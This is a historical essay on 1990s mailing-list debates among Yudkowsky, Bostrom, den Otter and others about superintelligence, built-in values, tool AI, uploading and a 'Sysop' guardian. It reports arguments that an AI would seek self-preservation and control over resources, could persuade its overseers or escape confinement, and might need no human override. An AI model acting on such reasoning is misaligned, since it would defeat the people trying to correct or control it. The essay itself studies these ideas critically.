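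*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the EA Forum, quotes Bostrom's more modest 2002 version of the argument. He argued that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive machines and adequate defences, while developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. His argument depends on nanotechnology being close enough to matter, but not on the war being inevitable. The forecast war did not happen by 2015, and nobody has yet built a general assembler, so the race was much less urgent than Yudkowsky believed.

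Den Otter accepted that nanotechnology was dangerous but thought Yudkowsky had the two threats in the wrong order. In March 1999 he compared superhuman minds with nanotechnic armies as "God vs monkeys with fancy toys", and suggested moving to Mars while research on uploading continued. A year later he still thought space was the only way out, but admitted, "Won't help you much against AI, of course, just nano." Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky* by proposing a Sysop, a superintelligence that would let people do almost anything except harm one another. He thought a seed AI with those instructions was realistic before 2015, but uploading a thousand people at once, as den Otter wanted, was not.

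### Whether fears about AI came from nanotechnology

Some arguments about nanotechnology closely resemble arguments about AI, but the dates do not show borrowing in only one direction.

| Idea | Applied to nanotechnology | Applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A small early lead becomes control of the world | Bostrom, August 1997 | Clemmensen, September and October 1996 |
| Gradual stages prevent a sudden lead | Feynman, August 1997 | Sandberg, September 1996 |
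| One guardian prevents everyone else's attacks | Yudkowsky, August 1997 | Yudkowsky, March 2000 |

The idea of a guardian may well have come from the debate about goo, since Yudkowsky wrote both versions of the idea. Bostrom's virtual world of August 1997 resembles the Sysop even more closely, because it too would make harmful acts impossible. The idea of a runaway lead had been applied to AI on the public list almost a year before Bostrom's thread. When Bostrom explained how a leading nanopower might stay ahead, he expected machine intelligence to speed up the design of its weapons, so he used an argument about AI to support a fear about nanotechnology.

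The missing messages from before July 1996 could change the order in the table. Members also shared sources. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* says that, since the institute's first conference, people at its meetings had discussed which technology would come first. It also notes that Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had already covered AI.

The fear that an AI might have dangerous aims of its own could not have come from the debate about goo. Goo has no aims, and a nanotechnic weapon is dangerous because of what its owner wants. In September 1997 Bostrom repeated Drexler's warning that a state might get rid of its people and replace them with obedient AIs, but the threat there was still the state. In 1998 he described a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches, which would be dangerous even without a malicious owner.

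## Would a superintelligence be moral without being made so?

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would be moral without being made so if objective morality exists, meaning that there are correct answers about what to do, whatever anyone wants. He thought it would find those answers and follow them, so its builders should not give it fixed values. Bostrom thought a mind could know what was good without caring about it, so its builders had to make it care. They argued about this on the list from 4 to 7 December. Brown joined in on the last day with a plan for a machine too limited to need morals.

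### An AI without orders

Yudkowsky was already working on *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his online design for a seed AI, which included a rule he called the Prime Directive: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." He was arguing against the influence of the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose robots must obey three built-in laws, the first of which forbids harming people. On 11 September 1998 Yudkowsky called such laws "coercions". He complained that readers of stories about mad robots always wanted to add more coercions, even though the coercions had driven the robots mad.

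Broderick asked how any "limited mortal" could know in advance what another intelligence would consider arbitrary. Yudkowsky admitted the rule might be impossible to keep, but thought people should never break it on purpose. Lorrey then proposed a single law requiring the AI to pursue its rational long-term self-interest, which he expected would stop it from harming others. Yudkowsky answered on 14 September that there should be "no basic rules at all", not even one about serving the truth. The AI would have to guess what was right, as an honest person does.

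Yudkowsky was just as suspicious of the goals humans are born with. On 2 December he told Paul Hughes, another member, that anyone who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings" (Yudkowsky, 1998). He wanted real answers, and said that if there were none, "then mine are as good as anyone's". That conclusion follows only for someone who gives no weight to what people want, because even if there are no real answers, Hughes could still lose a life he wanted to keep.

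Two days later Yudkowsky told Hughes that, if anything mattered at all, he was 98% sure that the singularity was good and 40% sure that human awareness was. He wrote that he had no plan to exterminate anyone, but that he would accept a superintelligence's judgment even if he knew it would mean our deaths. Hughes replied with the example of the Borg, *Star Trek* villains with far better technology than ours, who absorb other species to perfect themselves. He asked whether Yudkowsky would choose to join them if they arrived that day. It was a good question, because Yudkowsky needed some reason to think that a more advanced mind would be right as well as powerful.

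### Whether people already know some of the answers

The exchange with Bostrom began on 4 December. Yudkowsky had based his case for the singularity on the premise that "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." Bostrom thought this was false, because probably everybody on the list knew that it was wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun, and they could write down many similar truths. One of them might be that people now alive should get the chance to live through the singularity, in which case it would be right to postpone it for a year if that greatly improved their chance.

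Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He put the probability that such torture was "not right" at 90% or more, and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he did not think humans had to weigh their own survival when deciding how fast to go. If human survival really mattered, the same reasoning would bind the superintelligences and they would protect humans, and if the reasoning was wrong, they would rightly ignore it. He conceded that if morality did not bind them at all, "we have a REAL problem", and he knew no way of finding out "short of trying it".

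A bad result might leave nobody to learn from that experiment. Bostrom's case for waiting also did not require certainty that survival matters. A good chance that it does would justify a year's delay if the delay helped enough. Bostrom said he could "know" something without being 100% certain of it, and on 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) replied that they were "basically in agreement". They agreed about the use of the word, but still disagreed about the year's delay. Yudkowsky did not mind when the singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so, but he thought that any delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself.

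Bostrom had also expected the objection that human morality is an accident of evolution. He replied that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, but are no less real. He added that "good" is a human word, so its meaning probably has something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky parodied the passage by rewriting it as a defence of the flat Earth, set 500 years earlier. The parody is clever, but people could test the shape of the Earth by observing ships and shadows, and Yudkowsky did not say how to test a moral claim.

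Finney pressed him on this the same day. He described a moral system as a procedure that ranks the possible actions in a given situation. There are probably infinitely many such procedures, so he asked what makes one objective. Yudkowsky could say only that he hoped for an explanation on a level "from which you and I look like goldfish". When asked whether objective morality existed, he wrote that the only honest answer was "I don't know". His plan therefore had no fallback if a superintelligence looked for objective morality and found none.

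### Knowing and caring

Bostrom's next message addressed the gap that Yudkowsky had admitted. "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral," he wrote, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December. He pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but treated how much weight it gave them in its plans as a separate question. He concluded that builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives, attached to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

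Bostrom rejected what philosophers call moral internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motive to do it. The opposite view is called externalism. This term can confuse anyone searching the archive, because Yudkowsky used "Externalism" for his own assumptions and "External morality" for objective morality.

Wicked geniuses are human, with an evolved capacity for sympathy and shame that a program would lack unless somebody put it there. If even they can understand morality and ignore it, a machine should be able to do so at least as easily. Yudkowsky could have answered that wicked geniuses are not intelligent enough, but that reply would leave out this difference between them and a machine.

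In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the point into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his 1998 message, he had only doubted that intelligence brings morality, and he had assumed that there were moral truths for a superintelligence to recognise. The thesis does not need that assumption. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing first that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Neither version predicts which goals an AI will have in practice, and a builder who wants a moral AI may still manage to make one.

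Yudkowsky came to agree with Bostrom, and in 2004 he called his old belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. On Econlib, Caplan (2016) answered a list of Yudkowsky's statements that included "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed with the first and found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge.

Some people still hoped that greater intelligence would bring greater virtue after Yudkowsky had stopped believing it. Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, argued that humans have become better by becoming smarter, and that AIs will evolve "unselfish genes" and a morality better than ours. His argument relied on evolution, which needs many AIs and conditions that reward the unselfish ones, whereas Yudkowsky in 1998 expected a single mind to reason its way to the truth.

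### What built-in values might do

Yudkowsky thought the moral drives Bostrom proposed were "exactly the wrong answer". In his message of 6 December, he first objected that builders might define "human" too rigidly when telling an AI to preserve human life. The AI might then keep a person alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to upload because an upload would not count as human, and forbidding any change that would relieve their boredom. Yudkowsky said he would rather die quickly. He also worried that a superintelligence that knew what was good but had orders to do something else "might try to remove the source of the conflict".

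Yudkowsky's example of the screaming immortal is a strong objection to giving an AI a rule and relying on its exact words. AI researchers now accept that this problem is real, and know of many programs that have followed instructions literally in ways nobody wanted. But most of them conclude that builders must specify goals better, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that builders should not specify goals at all. His example also shows why an AI with nearly the right values could be worse than one with none. A machine that cared nothing for humans might kill them, but it would have no reason to keep them alive and miserable.

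He then argued that any errors in the initial values would "either cancel out or amplify". If they cancelled out, the AI would arrive at the correct morality anyway. If they amplified, it would become more insane as it became more intelligent, and the result might be a hell beyond human imagination.

Yudkowsky left out the possibility that an error might stay the same size. An AI that wants slightly the wrong thing could go on wanting exactly that and do more damage as it grows more powerful, like the superintelligence Bostrom had imagined in September turning the universe into park benches. Yudkowsky's conclusion that small errors can be disastrous therefore still holds, but his own plan has the same weakness. People would also have to build the AI that seeks correct answers, and a slight error in how it recognises a correct answer could do just as much harm.

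Yudkowsky gave coercion a 1% chance of leading to paradise in a case where the alternative was extermination. Even then, people would have to stop enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same coercions. He thought making coercions last in humans was a hundred times less likely, which makes the chance one in 10,000. He did not explain either figure.

Yudkowsky's last objection was moral. Bostrom had written that, moral or not, people would want superintelligences to be kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky called this as immoral as torturing children to death, "but with a much higher certainty of evil". That higher certainty does not fit his own estimates. On 4 December he had been at least 90% sure that torture was not right, but he gave human awareness a 40% chance of being good. Someone with those beliefs might call preserving humanity risky, but could hardly call it more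 certain to be evil than torture.

### Safeguards, votes and insurance

Bostrom (1998) answered on the evening of 7 December. He proposed two steps:

1. Define a moral system that greatly values our survival and our gradual change into posthumans.
2. Give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system.

He thought the definitions would not have to be perfect, because a superintelligence could work out how people intended them to apply to particular cases. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, he replied, "Then possibly we're fucked."

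Bostrom considered the risk of endless screaming slim, and thought safeguards could reduce it further. He suggested, for example, a clause letting humans or their descendants vote to overrule the system's other laws, so that the trapped immortals could vote themselves free. This resembles what AI safety researchers now call corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. But Bostrom's voters could only overrule laws, and the AI would presumably count the votes and carry out the result. A superintelligence aiming for a particular outcome might easily persuade the voters. Uploading, which members had discussed for years in other threads, adds another problem. If descendants can vote and uploads count as descendants, a person who makes a million copies may gain a million votes.

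Yudkowsky had compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard as early as possible and "try to get into the driver's seat", because boarding would get harder as the truck sped up. Muehlhauser and Helm later discussed much the same plan, which is to program an AI to want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control.

Bostrom said he and Yudkowsky would have to agree to disagree about whether favouring humans was moral. He would do it even if it were slightly immoral, because people want to survive and should not have to engineer "our own martyrdom". He added an argument he thought Yudkowsky could accept. The universe has plenty of resources, and keeping humans would use few of them. If a selfish superintelligence destroyed human life, and that life turned out to have had great moral value, the result would be hundreds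 of times worse than what Hitler did. Bostrom therefore called protecting humans "a wise moral insurance policy".

The table shows when the policy would help. It uses Yudkowsky's figure of 40% for the chance that human survival is good, and an invented figure of 10% for the chance that a superintelligence left to itself would not be moral.

| | Survival is good (40%) | Survival is not good (60%) |
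|---|---|---|
| The AI would be moral anyway (90%) | 36%: protection changes nothing | 54%: protection wastes resources |
| The AI would not be moral (10%) | 4%: protection saves humanity | 6%: little lost, as the AI would not have used the resources well |

On these numbers, the policy wastes resources about fourteen times as often as it saves humanity. It still makes sense if saving humanity is worth more than fourteen times the resources wasted, which seems likely if humans need only a tiny part of the universe. Yudkowsky's better reply would have been that the policy itself is dangerous, because a badly made moral drive could create the hell he had described. The argument then depends on whether people can build such a drive safely, and in December neither man had much evidence about that.

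John Clark also distrusted built-in restrictions. He thought they would make an AI more likely to go insane, and that nobody could outsmart a mind so much more intelligent than a person. Bostrom replied on 8 December that he wanted to choose values that would leave superintelligences with no wish to hurt us, rather than restrain them. He wrote, "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." This reply addresses Clark's objection better than it addresses Yudkowsky's fear that an AI would do terrible things because it sincerely wanted what its builders had told it to want.

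### Brown's tool

Early on 7 December, hours before Bostrom's reply, Brown (1998) asked why anyone should build a seed AI in the first place. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people could not impose lasting constraints on such a complex self-modifying system. But he thought this was a reason to build something else. He would start from Yudkowsky's design and make three changes:

- The program has one goal, and it stops running when it has achieved that goal.
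- Its parts can exchange information, but none of them exists to think about thinking.
- It can write and change other programs, but it cannot rewrite itself while it is running.

Brown expected this to produce "a very powerful tool, rather than a sentient being". It would improve more slowly than a seed AI, but people could build it much sooner and use it to raise their own intelligence before an AI could take over the world.

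The stopping rule suits a task with an obvious end, such as finding the factors of a number. It is much less helpful for a task like curing ageing, where the program has to judge whether it has finished. To make sure, it might keep testing and gathering resources for a very long time, and stopping would not undo any harm it had already done.

Leaving out self-examination could make the tool much less useful. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s, worked by tracking which of its own rules of thumb succeeded and revising them. Brown's tool would have to solve new problems without learning this way, or else do some of the self-examination he wanted to exclude.

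The ban on the tool rewriting itself has the largest loophole, because Brown wanted the tool to help write better AIs. If it writes an improved version and a person starts that version, the improvement continues with one extra step. The person can inspect the new program and refuse to run it, but that is an advantage only if they understand the program. Today's AI models mostly fit Brown's rule, since they do not retrain themselves during a task, but companies use them to help develop the next models.

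On 7 January 1999, Brown listed six conditions that would all have to hold before a self-improving AI became a danger. One was that an AI able to program as well as a person arrives before human enhancement makes much progress. The tool was meant to prevent this by speeding up enhancement. But another condition was that humans can build an AI that programs that well, and a successful tool might well be such an AI.

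The closest later idea to Brown's is "tool AI", a system that works out answers or plans and leaves people to act on them. Brown limited how many goals his program had and how it could change, but he did not forbid it to act. A ban on acting would matter more than the other three restrictions if someone asked the program to win a war.

### Whether the values would last

The argument resumed in February 1999, after Bostrom presented the *Transhumanist FAQ*, a long introduction to transhumanism. The FAQ proposed making tolerance and respect for human well-being part of "an inviolable moral code" in a superintelligence's programming. Yudkowsky asked him to add that some people, including Brown and himself, thought this would be "a hideous mistake". Yudkowsky thought Moravec might agree, but Bostrom replied that Moravec's new book, *Robot*, called for laws requiring that robots be "securely nice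 in the first place".

Brown's objection was partly moral. A tool could have fixed instructions, Brown argued, but giving a sentient being a moral code it could never change was a form of mind control. Bostrom answered on 24 February that the AI could be free to change its fundamental values, because it would not want to. For example, someone who cares about human rights can see that if they stopped caring, human rights would suffer, which gives them a reason to go on caring.

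Yudkowsky offered himself as a counterexample. He was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because it was a product of evolution. He wrote on 28 February that his fundamental values had changed from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and then to "do what is right". Bostrom replied that professed values are often more like official policies than real motives, and that people's deepest values can change, as at puberty, but not by rational choice. He also thought "do what is right" had almost no content.

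Bostrom risked making his claim true by definition, since whenever somebody chose to give up a value, he could say it had not been fundamental. When Yudkowsky asked for a definition, Bostrom invented RatioBot, a robot on a computer screen. It has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of its world. It simulates every sequence of ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. The values in the list are fundamental. A smarter version could also choose subgoals to help it plan further ahead, but those subgoals would not be fundamental.

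If RatioBot could edit its list, it would judge the edit by the numbers already there, and an edit that made it pursue something else would usually score badly. But this reasoning applies only to a mind with such a list. In December, Hanson (1998) had challenged Brown's prediction that a designed AI would have a "unified will", with one mechanism for choosing goals. He pointed out that many AI programs already had conflicting goals, and that "few things are obvious" about how to organise an advanced AI. His doubt applies to Bostrom's argument too, because a mind with several competing drives might change its values whenever one drive grew stronger relative to the others.

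Brown also worried that the AI's values might change as it thought about them. It might start with a rule against harming humans, extend the rule to all sentient life and then to all living things, and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought builders could easily prevent this by giving the AI a desire to interpret its values as they had intended. He thought the problem would get easier with a superintelligence, because people could state its values in ordinary language. That would help it understand them, but Bostrom had told Brown the day before that "understanding is not enough; the will must also be there". Builders would have to create the desire to follow their intentions in an early, less intelligent version, before it could explain to them what they had meant.

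Yudkowsky argued that an AI needed no initial goals. He had claimed that a reasoning system would produce its own goals whatever it started with. Bostrom replied, "What?!?" Yudkowsky's reasoning was that a mind unsure of what matters would still have reason to prefer some choices to others. An AI might think there is a 99% chance that nothing matters and a 1% chance that action A is truly better than action B. It loses nothing by choosing A if nothing matters, and it may gain something if A is better.

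The example works only if the AI has more reason to suspect that A is better than to suspect that B is, and if it already prefers to do what is truly better. In March Yudkowsky wrote that he had separated his design from objective morality, and that the AI would assume that one of its options was "most correct". Somebody would still have to make it choose that option, which is very close to giving it a moral drive without specifying what is moral. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later considered telling an AI to do whatever is morally right, but he treated this as a goal that builders would have to install.

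Asked whether superhuman minds could wipe humanity out, Yudkowsky wrote on 2 March that he was content to let them judge, but would "actively oppose ANY attempt", because any mind intelligent enough to be sure it was right could succeed in spite of him. Later that month he called the chance of such minds treating us well "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Brown, who quoted the remark, was more optimistic. He couldn't see a superintelligence being concerned about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". In the list that Caplan answered, Yudkowsky warned that one could be, and gave the paperclip maximiser as his example.

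### The paper Bostrom planned

In his reply of 7 December, Bostrom called the control of a superintelligence "an interesting topic" and said he hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas. No such paper from that winter is known. On 20 February, in *The FAQ is completed!*, Bostrom (1999) explained that he had been reading the list without posting because he was very busy with his doctorate and other things. The *FAQ* had grown to more than 15,000 words, and its passage on an inviolable moral code may have been all he had time to write on the subject.

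The nearest known successor is Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which still held that a superintelligence might be better than people at moral reasoning but that its designers would have to choose its motives. Bostrom said its top goal should be "friendliness", a term for which he cited Yudkowsky, who by then was designing "benevolent goal architectures" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Bostrom repeated the argument that an AI with a friendly top goal would not want to lose it, but this time he limited the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal and recommended building superintelligences that way.

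Bostrom also had better answers to some of the list's objections. Builders would not have to define every term, because they could ask the superintelligence what they would have wanted if they had thought for a very long time with better minds. This replaced the vote of 1998 and is harder to manipulate, but people would have to trust the AI's account of what they would have thought. The paper has a milder version of Yudkowsky's screaming immortal, a "false utopia" that looks desirable at first but has permanently lost something essential to human life. It also uses paperclips as an example where the list had used park benches. Bostrom accepted that people might build superintelligences limited to a few kinds of problem, as Brown had hoped to do, but thought that a general one would make its own plans and was not "a mere tool". Even one confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers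 into letting it out.

The paper is more about choosing a goal than about controlling the machine that has it. Bostrom wrote that the question of how to understand friendliness and build it into an AI "merits further consideration". In four years he had made his first step much clearer, but he still had no method for the second.

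## Should people upload themselves before anyone builds an AI?

Den Otter thought they should. He expected any superintelligence to treat other minds as threats, so he thought the only safe course was to become one first. Yudkowsky thought the attempt would fail, and that even a completely selfish person should help build an AI instead. They argued about it on and off from March 1999 to March 2000.

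On 25 March 1999 den Otter wrote that any Power "which isn't you", whether it started as an AI or as somebody else's upload, was an unacceptable threat because no human could predict what it would do. He concluded that a rational person would delay the singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself", meaning become superintelligent.

### Who would go first

Michael Lorrey pointed out that if everyone guarded against even one Power getting ahead of them, nobody would ever upload, since "Someone has to be first". He suggested questioning the candidates with lie detectors and having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that lie detectors would catch only bad liars, and that even the most benevolent person might turn murderous after becoming a Power. He proposed that a small group pool their money and transcend at the same moment. He trusted nobody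 in it, but hoped an equal start would make trust less necessary.

Yudkowsky answered that if only one human could become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else. He said den Otter's chance of winning would start at one in six billion, and nothing den Otter did could raise it above one in a hundred. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that AIs would be friendly and upgrade people gently.

Later that day Yudkowsky added that he wouldn't trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code. He would sooner trust Elisson, the AI he was designing, and thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because den Otter didn't know how it worked. This argument assumes that someone who reads a mind's code can tell what it will do. That was plausible for a program written by hand, although Elisson was still only a design, but it is much less plausible for today's trained models.

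In July the two men argued about test subjects. Yudkowsky expected the first uploads to be "suicide volunteers", because a rough scan would probably come before a perfect one. Den Otter wanted to start with animals and then use people who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. Yudkowsky asked how den Otter would find such people without grabbing "random derelicts off the street", and how he would test the next stage, when an upload raises its own intelligence.

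Den Otter replied on 1 August that keen gamers would queue up for the "ultimate game", and that a procedure which left the brain intact would not be very risky. Once uploaded, he would run slow copies of himself, test different settings on them, and then end them or merge with them. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. Den Otter had suggested removing their free will, which would probably have been necessary, because copies of a man who put his own survival first would be unlikely to agree to these experiments.

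Den Otter also conceded that nobody could keep the group in step for long, and that "sooner or later it's every upload for himself". His plan therefore offered members a fair start but little safety afterwards.

### The timetable

On 22 July den Otter called Yudkowsky's approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal". Another subscriber, paul (1999), agreed in *IA vs. AI was: longevity vs singularity* and said he had been promoting intelligence amplification all along. Yudkowsky replied with much the same dates as before: nanotechnology in 2015, superhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He added that ordinary people could not upload until 2060, and worked out how long den Otter would have to hold everything else back. Den Otter answered that he needed to wait only for the first wave of uploads, because the singularity would follow immediately.

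| What the plan must prevent | Yudkowsky's count, to 2060 | Den Otter's count, to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 45 years | 25 years |
| Superhuman AI | 40 years | 20 years |
| Other people uploading first | 20 years | Not counted |

Den Otter's arithmetic was right, but his plan saved those twenty years by excluding almost everyone. He wrote that anyone serious about survival had to be in the first wave of uploads, and he advised readers to get rich.

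Den Otter also remarked, with a winking face, that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI "wouldn't be all that hard". Yudkowsky replied that one bullet would be enough, but that it would delay AI by only a few years and give people longer to destroy the planet with nanotechnology. He compared this approach to steering a car by shooting out the tyres. Den Otter thought an extra decade of life was worth having, and still feared superintelligence more than nanotechnology.

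Intelligence amplification caused much less disagreement than the thread's title, "IA vs. AI", suggests. In a passage den Otter quotes, Billy Brown argued that uploading was far harder than its supporters realised and that they should start with brain implants. He thought this would give people some benefit early and let them move into software gradually. Yudkowsky also approved of amplification, and objected only to waiting for uploads. He wrote that if uploading were likely to come before AI, he would be "a big uploading fan". He expected people with amplified intelligence to devote their lives to AI, so he thought amplification would help his side. He was presumably generalising from himself, since he considered himself a natural example of such a person.

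Max More preferred amplification for a different reason. He did not want something better to replace him, and wrote, "I want to *become* something better." Den Otter hoped that a breakthrough in enhancing the brain might change the order of events, and that leading AI researchers might change sides.

### The Sysop

Yudkowsky reopened the argument on 12 March 2000 with a proposal meant to give den Otter what he wanted. Both men believed that nobody could force a sufficiently advanced mind to obey rules. Yudkowsky argued that if all such minds eventually adopt the same goals, people can do nothing about it, and an upload is no safer than an AI. If they do not, a mind might keep its original goals because it has no reason to change them, which he called momentum. The AI would then follow its instructions "for lack of anything better to do".

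Yudkowsky wanted to give such instructions to the Sysop, a superintelligence named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would offer everyone the chance to upload and to raise their intelligence. To stop uploads from harming anyone, it would have to stay more intelligent than all of them and have either much stronger physical defences or control over their access to the outside world. He thought it would probably use the second method, a "Sysop API".

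An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. A word processor, for example, saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which can reject it, rather than by writing directly to the disk. Similarly, an upload who wanted to build a house on Mars would ask the Sysop, which would arrange it unless it harmed somebody. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel restrictive, because an upload could achieve any permitted goal as easily as the Sysop itself could.

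These instructions were a default, and Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to follow an objective morality instead if it discovered one. He had considered having the AI pause first and give uploaded humans about two million years of their own time to enjoy themselves. But he thought the AI would never pause, because it would reason that if it improved itself a little more, it would know whether pausing was right.

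He said it was "a realistic possibility" that a seed AI with these instructions could be built before 2015. Eight months earlier he had given 2020 as the date for AI at the current rate of progress, so he was presumably counting on a deliberate effort to save at least five years. Nobody built one by 2015, but he seems to have been right that AI would come before uploading.

### Whether survival means taking everything

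Den Otter's objection to the Sysop, as to every other Power, was that it would want to survive. Den Otter set out his reasoning most fully on 18 March:

1. A mind that wants to do anything has to stay alive to do it.
2. Survival requires control over one's surroundings, "the more the better".
3. Other intelligent beings reduce that control.
4. A rational mind therefore ranks them by how useful or threatening they are, and acts accordingly.

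The only others it could safely leave alone were those certain to stay insignificant and those who would always agree with it.

More had attacked an earlier version of this argument in July 1999. By the same reasoning, he wrote, parents should keep their children ignorant, because educated children become competitors. He thought a richer Africa would produce more ideas and goods for everyone, and that superintelligences would gain from trade too. Den Otter replied that trade was for the weak. A mind that could redesign itself could produce any ability it lacked, so other minds would be worth nothing to it, or less than nothing, since they might attack it or use up resources. More's examples involved humans trading with humans, so they do not show what a far superior mind would gain from us. But den Otter simply assumed that such a mind would do better by making everything itself than by trading.

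Yudkowsky first replied to step 1, writing in August 1999 that survival helps with most goals but not all. Someone who wanted to maximise human pleasure might rationally die in a raid on the headquarters of people trying to ban it. Even when survival is useful, it is a means to something else. Den Otter agreed that survival was an "auxiliary goal", but thought every mind would have to include it.

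In March 2000 Yudkowsky applied this to the Sysop. He argued that if its purpose was to let humans be all they could be, killing them or taking everything they needed would defeat that purpose. He conceded that an AI whose goal was to manufacture shoes might have a valid reason to destroy humans who threatened that goal, but said an AI whose goal was to protect humans would not.

That was a large concession, because it means den Otter's reasoning could apply to an AI with almost any goal that does not involve human welfare. In 2012 Bostrom included a similar idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in his theory of superintelligence. He argued that minds with very different final goals would have many of the same reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

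Den Otter answered that he did not expect the Sysop to kill people to protect them. He thought it might lose its instructions, because of a fault or some process nobody yet understood, and that killing people might then serve whatever goal replaced those instructions. Yudkowsky accepted that worries about other goals interfering were "legitimate". By then they disagreed mainly about whether the Sysop's goals would last.

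Yudkowsky also challenged step 3. He thought even a small Power could build a software enclosure, like the one that confines Java programs, that a larger Power could not escape. Minds inside it would be no threat, so the Sysop could let them live. But for this the Sysop would first have to control everything those minds might use against it. A goal of survival could therefore give it a reason to take control of all resources, but not to keep them for itself.

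### 30% against 0.1%

Yudkowsky argued that den Otter's group would need a Sysop anyway. If attack was easier than defence, a thousand new Powers would fight until only one remained, so each would have a 0.1% chance of surviving. They could avoid the war with a treaty, but would need a mind they all trusted to enforce it. He put the Sysop's chance of working at 30%. On 14 March he told the list that he wanted every major extropian to agree, and that, apart from these two numbers, "Everything else is irrelevant."

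A member called sayke replied that uploading had about a 70% chance of working for him and the Sysop no more than 0.1%. He cheerfully admitted he had made up his numbers, and asked where Yudkowsky had got his. When den Otter asked too, Yudkowsky admitted that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". Yudkowsky's own 0.1% figure, for uploading, was one winner divided by a thousand competitors. This assumed the uploads would fight to the end, but den Otter thought they would more likely compromise.

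Yudkowsky then defended giving the Sysop a 10 to 70% chance. He reasoned that nobody knew enough to be 90% sure that it was impossible to give an AI stable goals, or that all AIs would end up with the same hostile ones. But people can give a plan a low chance without being sure that it is impossible. A plan that needs ten independent things to go right, each with a 70% chance, has less than a 3% chance of working. Yudkowsky had used much the same reasoning against group uploading, which he said imposed too many "extra constraints".

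He also compared what each person could gain from the AI and from uploading. With the AI, each person had a 10 to 70% chance of getting about 10^47 particles to compute with, roughly an equal share of the solar system. With uploading, the chance of getting all 10^56 was between one in a billion and one in a thousand. If more particles are always proportionally better, these figures favour uploading, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^56 particles is worth 10^47 on average, which is more than a 70% chance of 10^47.

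Yudkowsky's comparison therefore works only if each extra particle is worth less than the one before. He believed this, writing that nobody could have "a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass". Den Otter replied that only a superintelligence could know that. But when Yudkowsky offered him a choice between a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system and a one-in-six-billion chance of all of it, Den Otter took the guaranteed share. He called the odds unrealistic, but his choice fits Yudkowsky's view.

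### Dan Fabulich's reply to both

Less than four hours after Yudkowsky posted the Sysop proposal, Dan Fabulich asked why people should not go into space and build the seed AI at the same time. He argued that the two projects needed different specialists, and that Yudkowsky could work on his AI from space by radio. Space would protect people from most dangers on Earth, but a hostile first Power would hunt them down wherever they went, whether or not they had uploaded. Fabulich thought den Otter might have good reasons for wanting nobody to build the AI, but called this "a totally unrealistic thing to hope for".

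Yudkowsky supported both uploading and AI but worried that den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. Fabulich asked whether that would mean outlawing debuggers, which help find faults in programs, since Yudkowsky's plan began with a better debugger. He added that with enough computing power people could find an AI by brute-force search.

Den Otter replied that he wanted AI "curbed", not necessarily by the state, and agreed that everyone should get into space. Fabulich had resolved their disagreement about space, but his plan did not protect den Otter from the AI he feared most. Two days later den Otter explained that private groups should persuade leading researchers and their funders to accept a compromise, such as mass uploading with the help of a weak AI. If that failed, the groups would have to use "more, um, *coercive* means".

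On 17 March another member, whose name is missing from the archived copy, objected that both men overestimated their own importance. The member said thousands of laboratories would decide the future, and called the idea that either man would create or become the first Power "simply a fantasy".

### Who would monitor the Sysop

Den Otter asked members how they would react if a government wanted to implant everybody with a chip that stopped them from harming one another. He guessed that most would object strongly, and asked why greater intelligence should make the same arrangement acceptable. Yudkowsky answered that people distrust governments because humans evolved to be corruptible, whereas an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. But Den Otter's objection also applied to an incorruptible ruler. He said he would rather be master of a limited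 territory than go anywhere with a "partial prison" in his head. Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy.

Den Otter also asked, "Who monitors the Sysop?" Yudkowsky had considered letting the programmers override it, but decided that the public anxiety this would cause, presumably about the programmers, would do more harm than having no override. Den Otter, however, was worried because nobody could stop the Sysop if it went wrong.

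He suggested building three to ten Sysops that acted by majority vote, like the computers on the Space Shuttle. Yudkowsky replied that anything a designer could do with a group of minds could also be done with one. Voting protects against a random fault in one machine, but Sysops with the same design might all make the same mistake.

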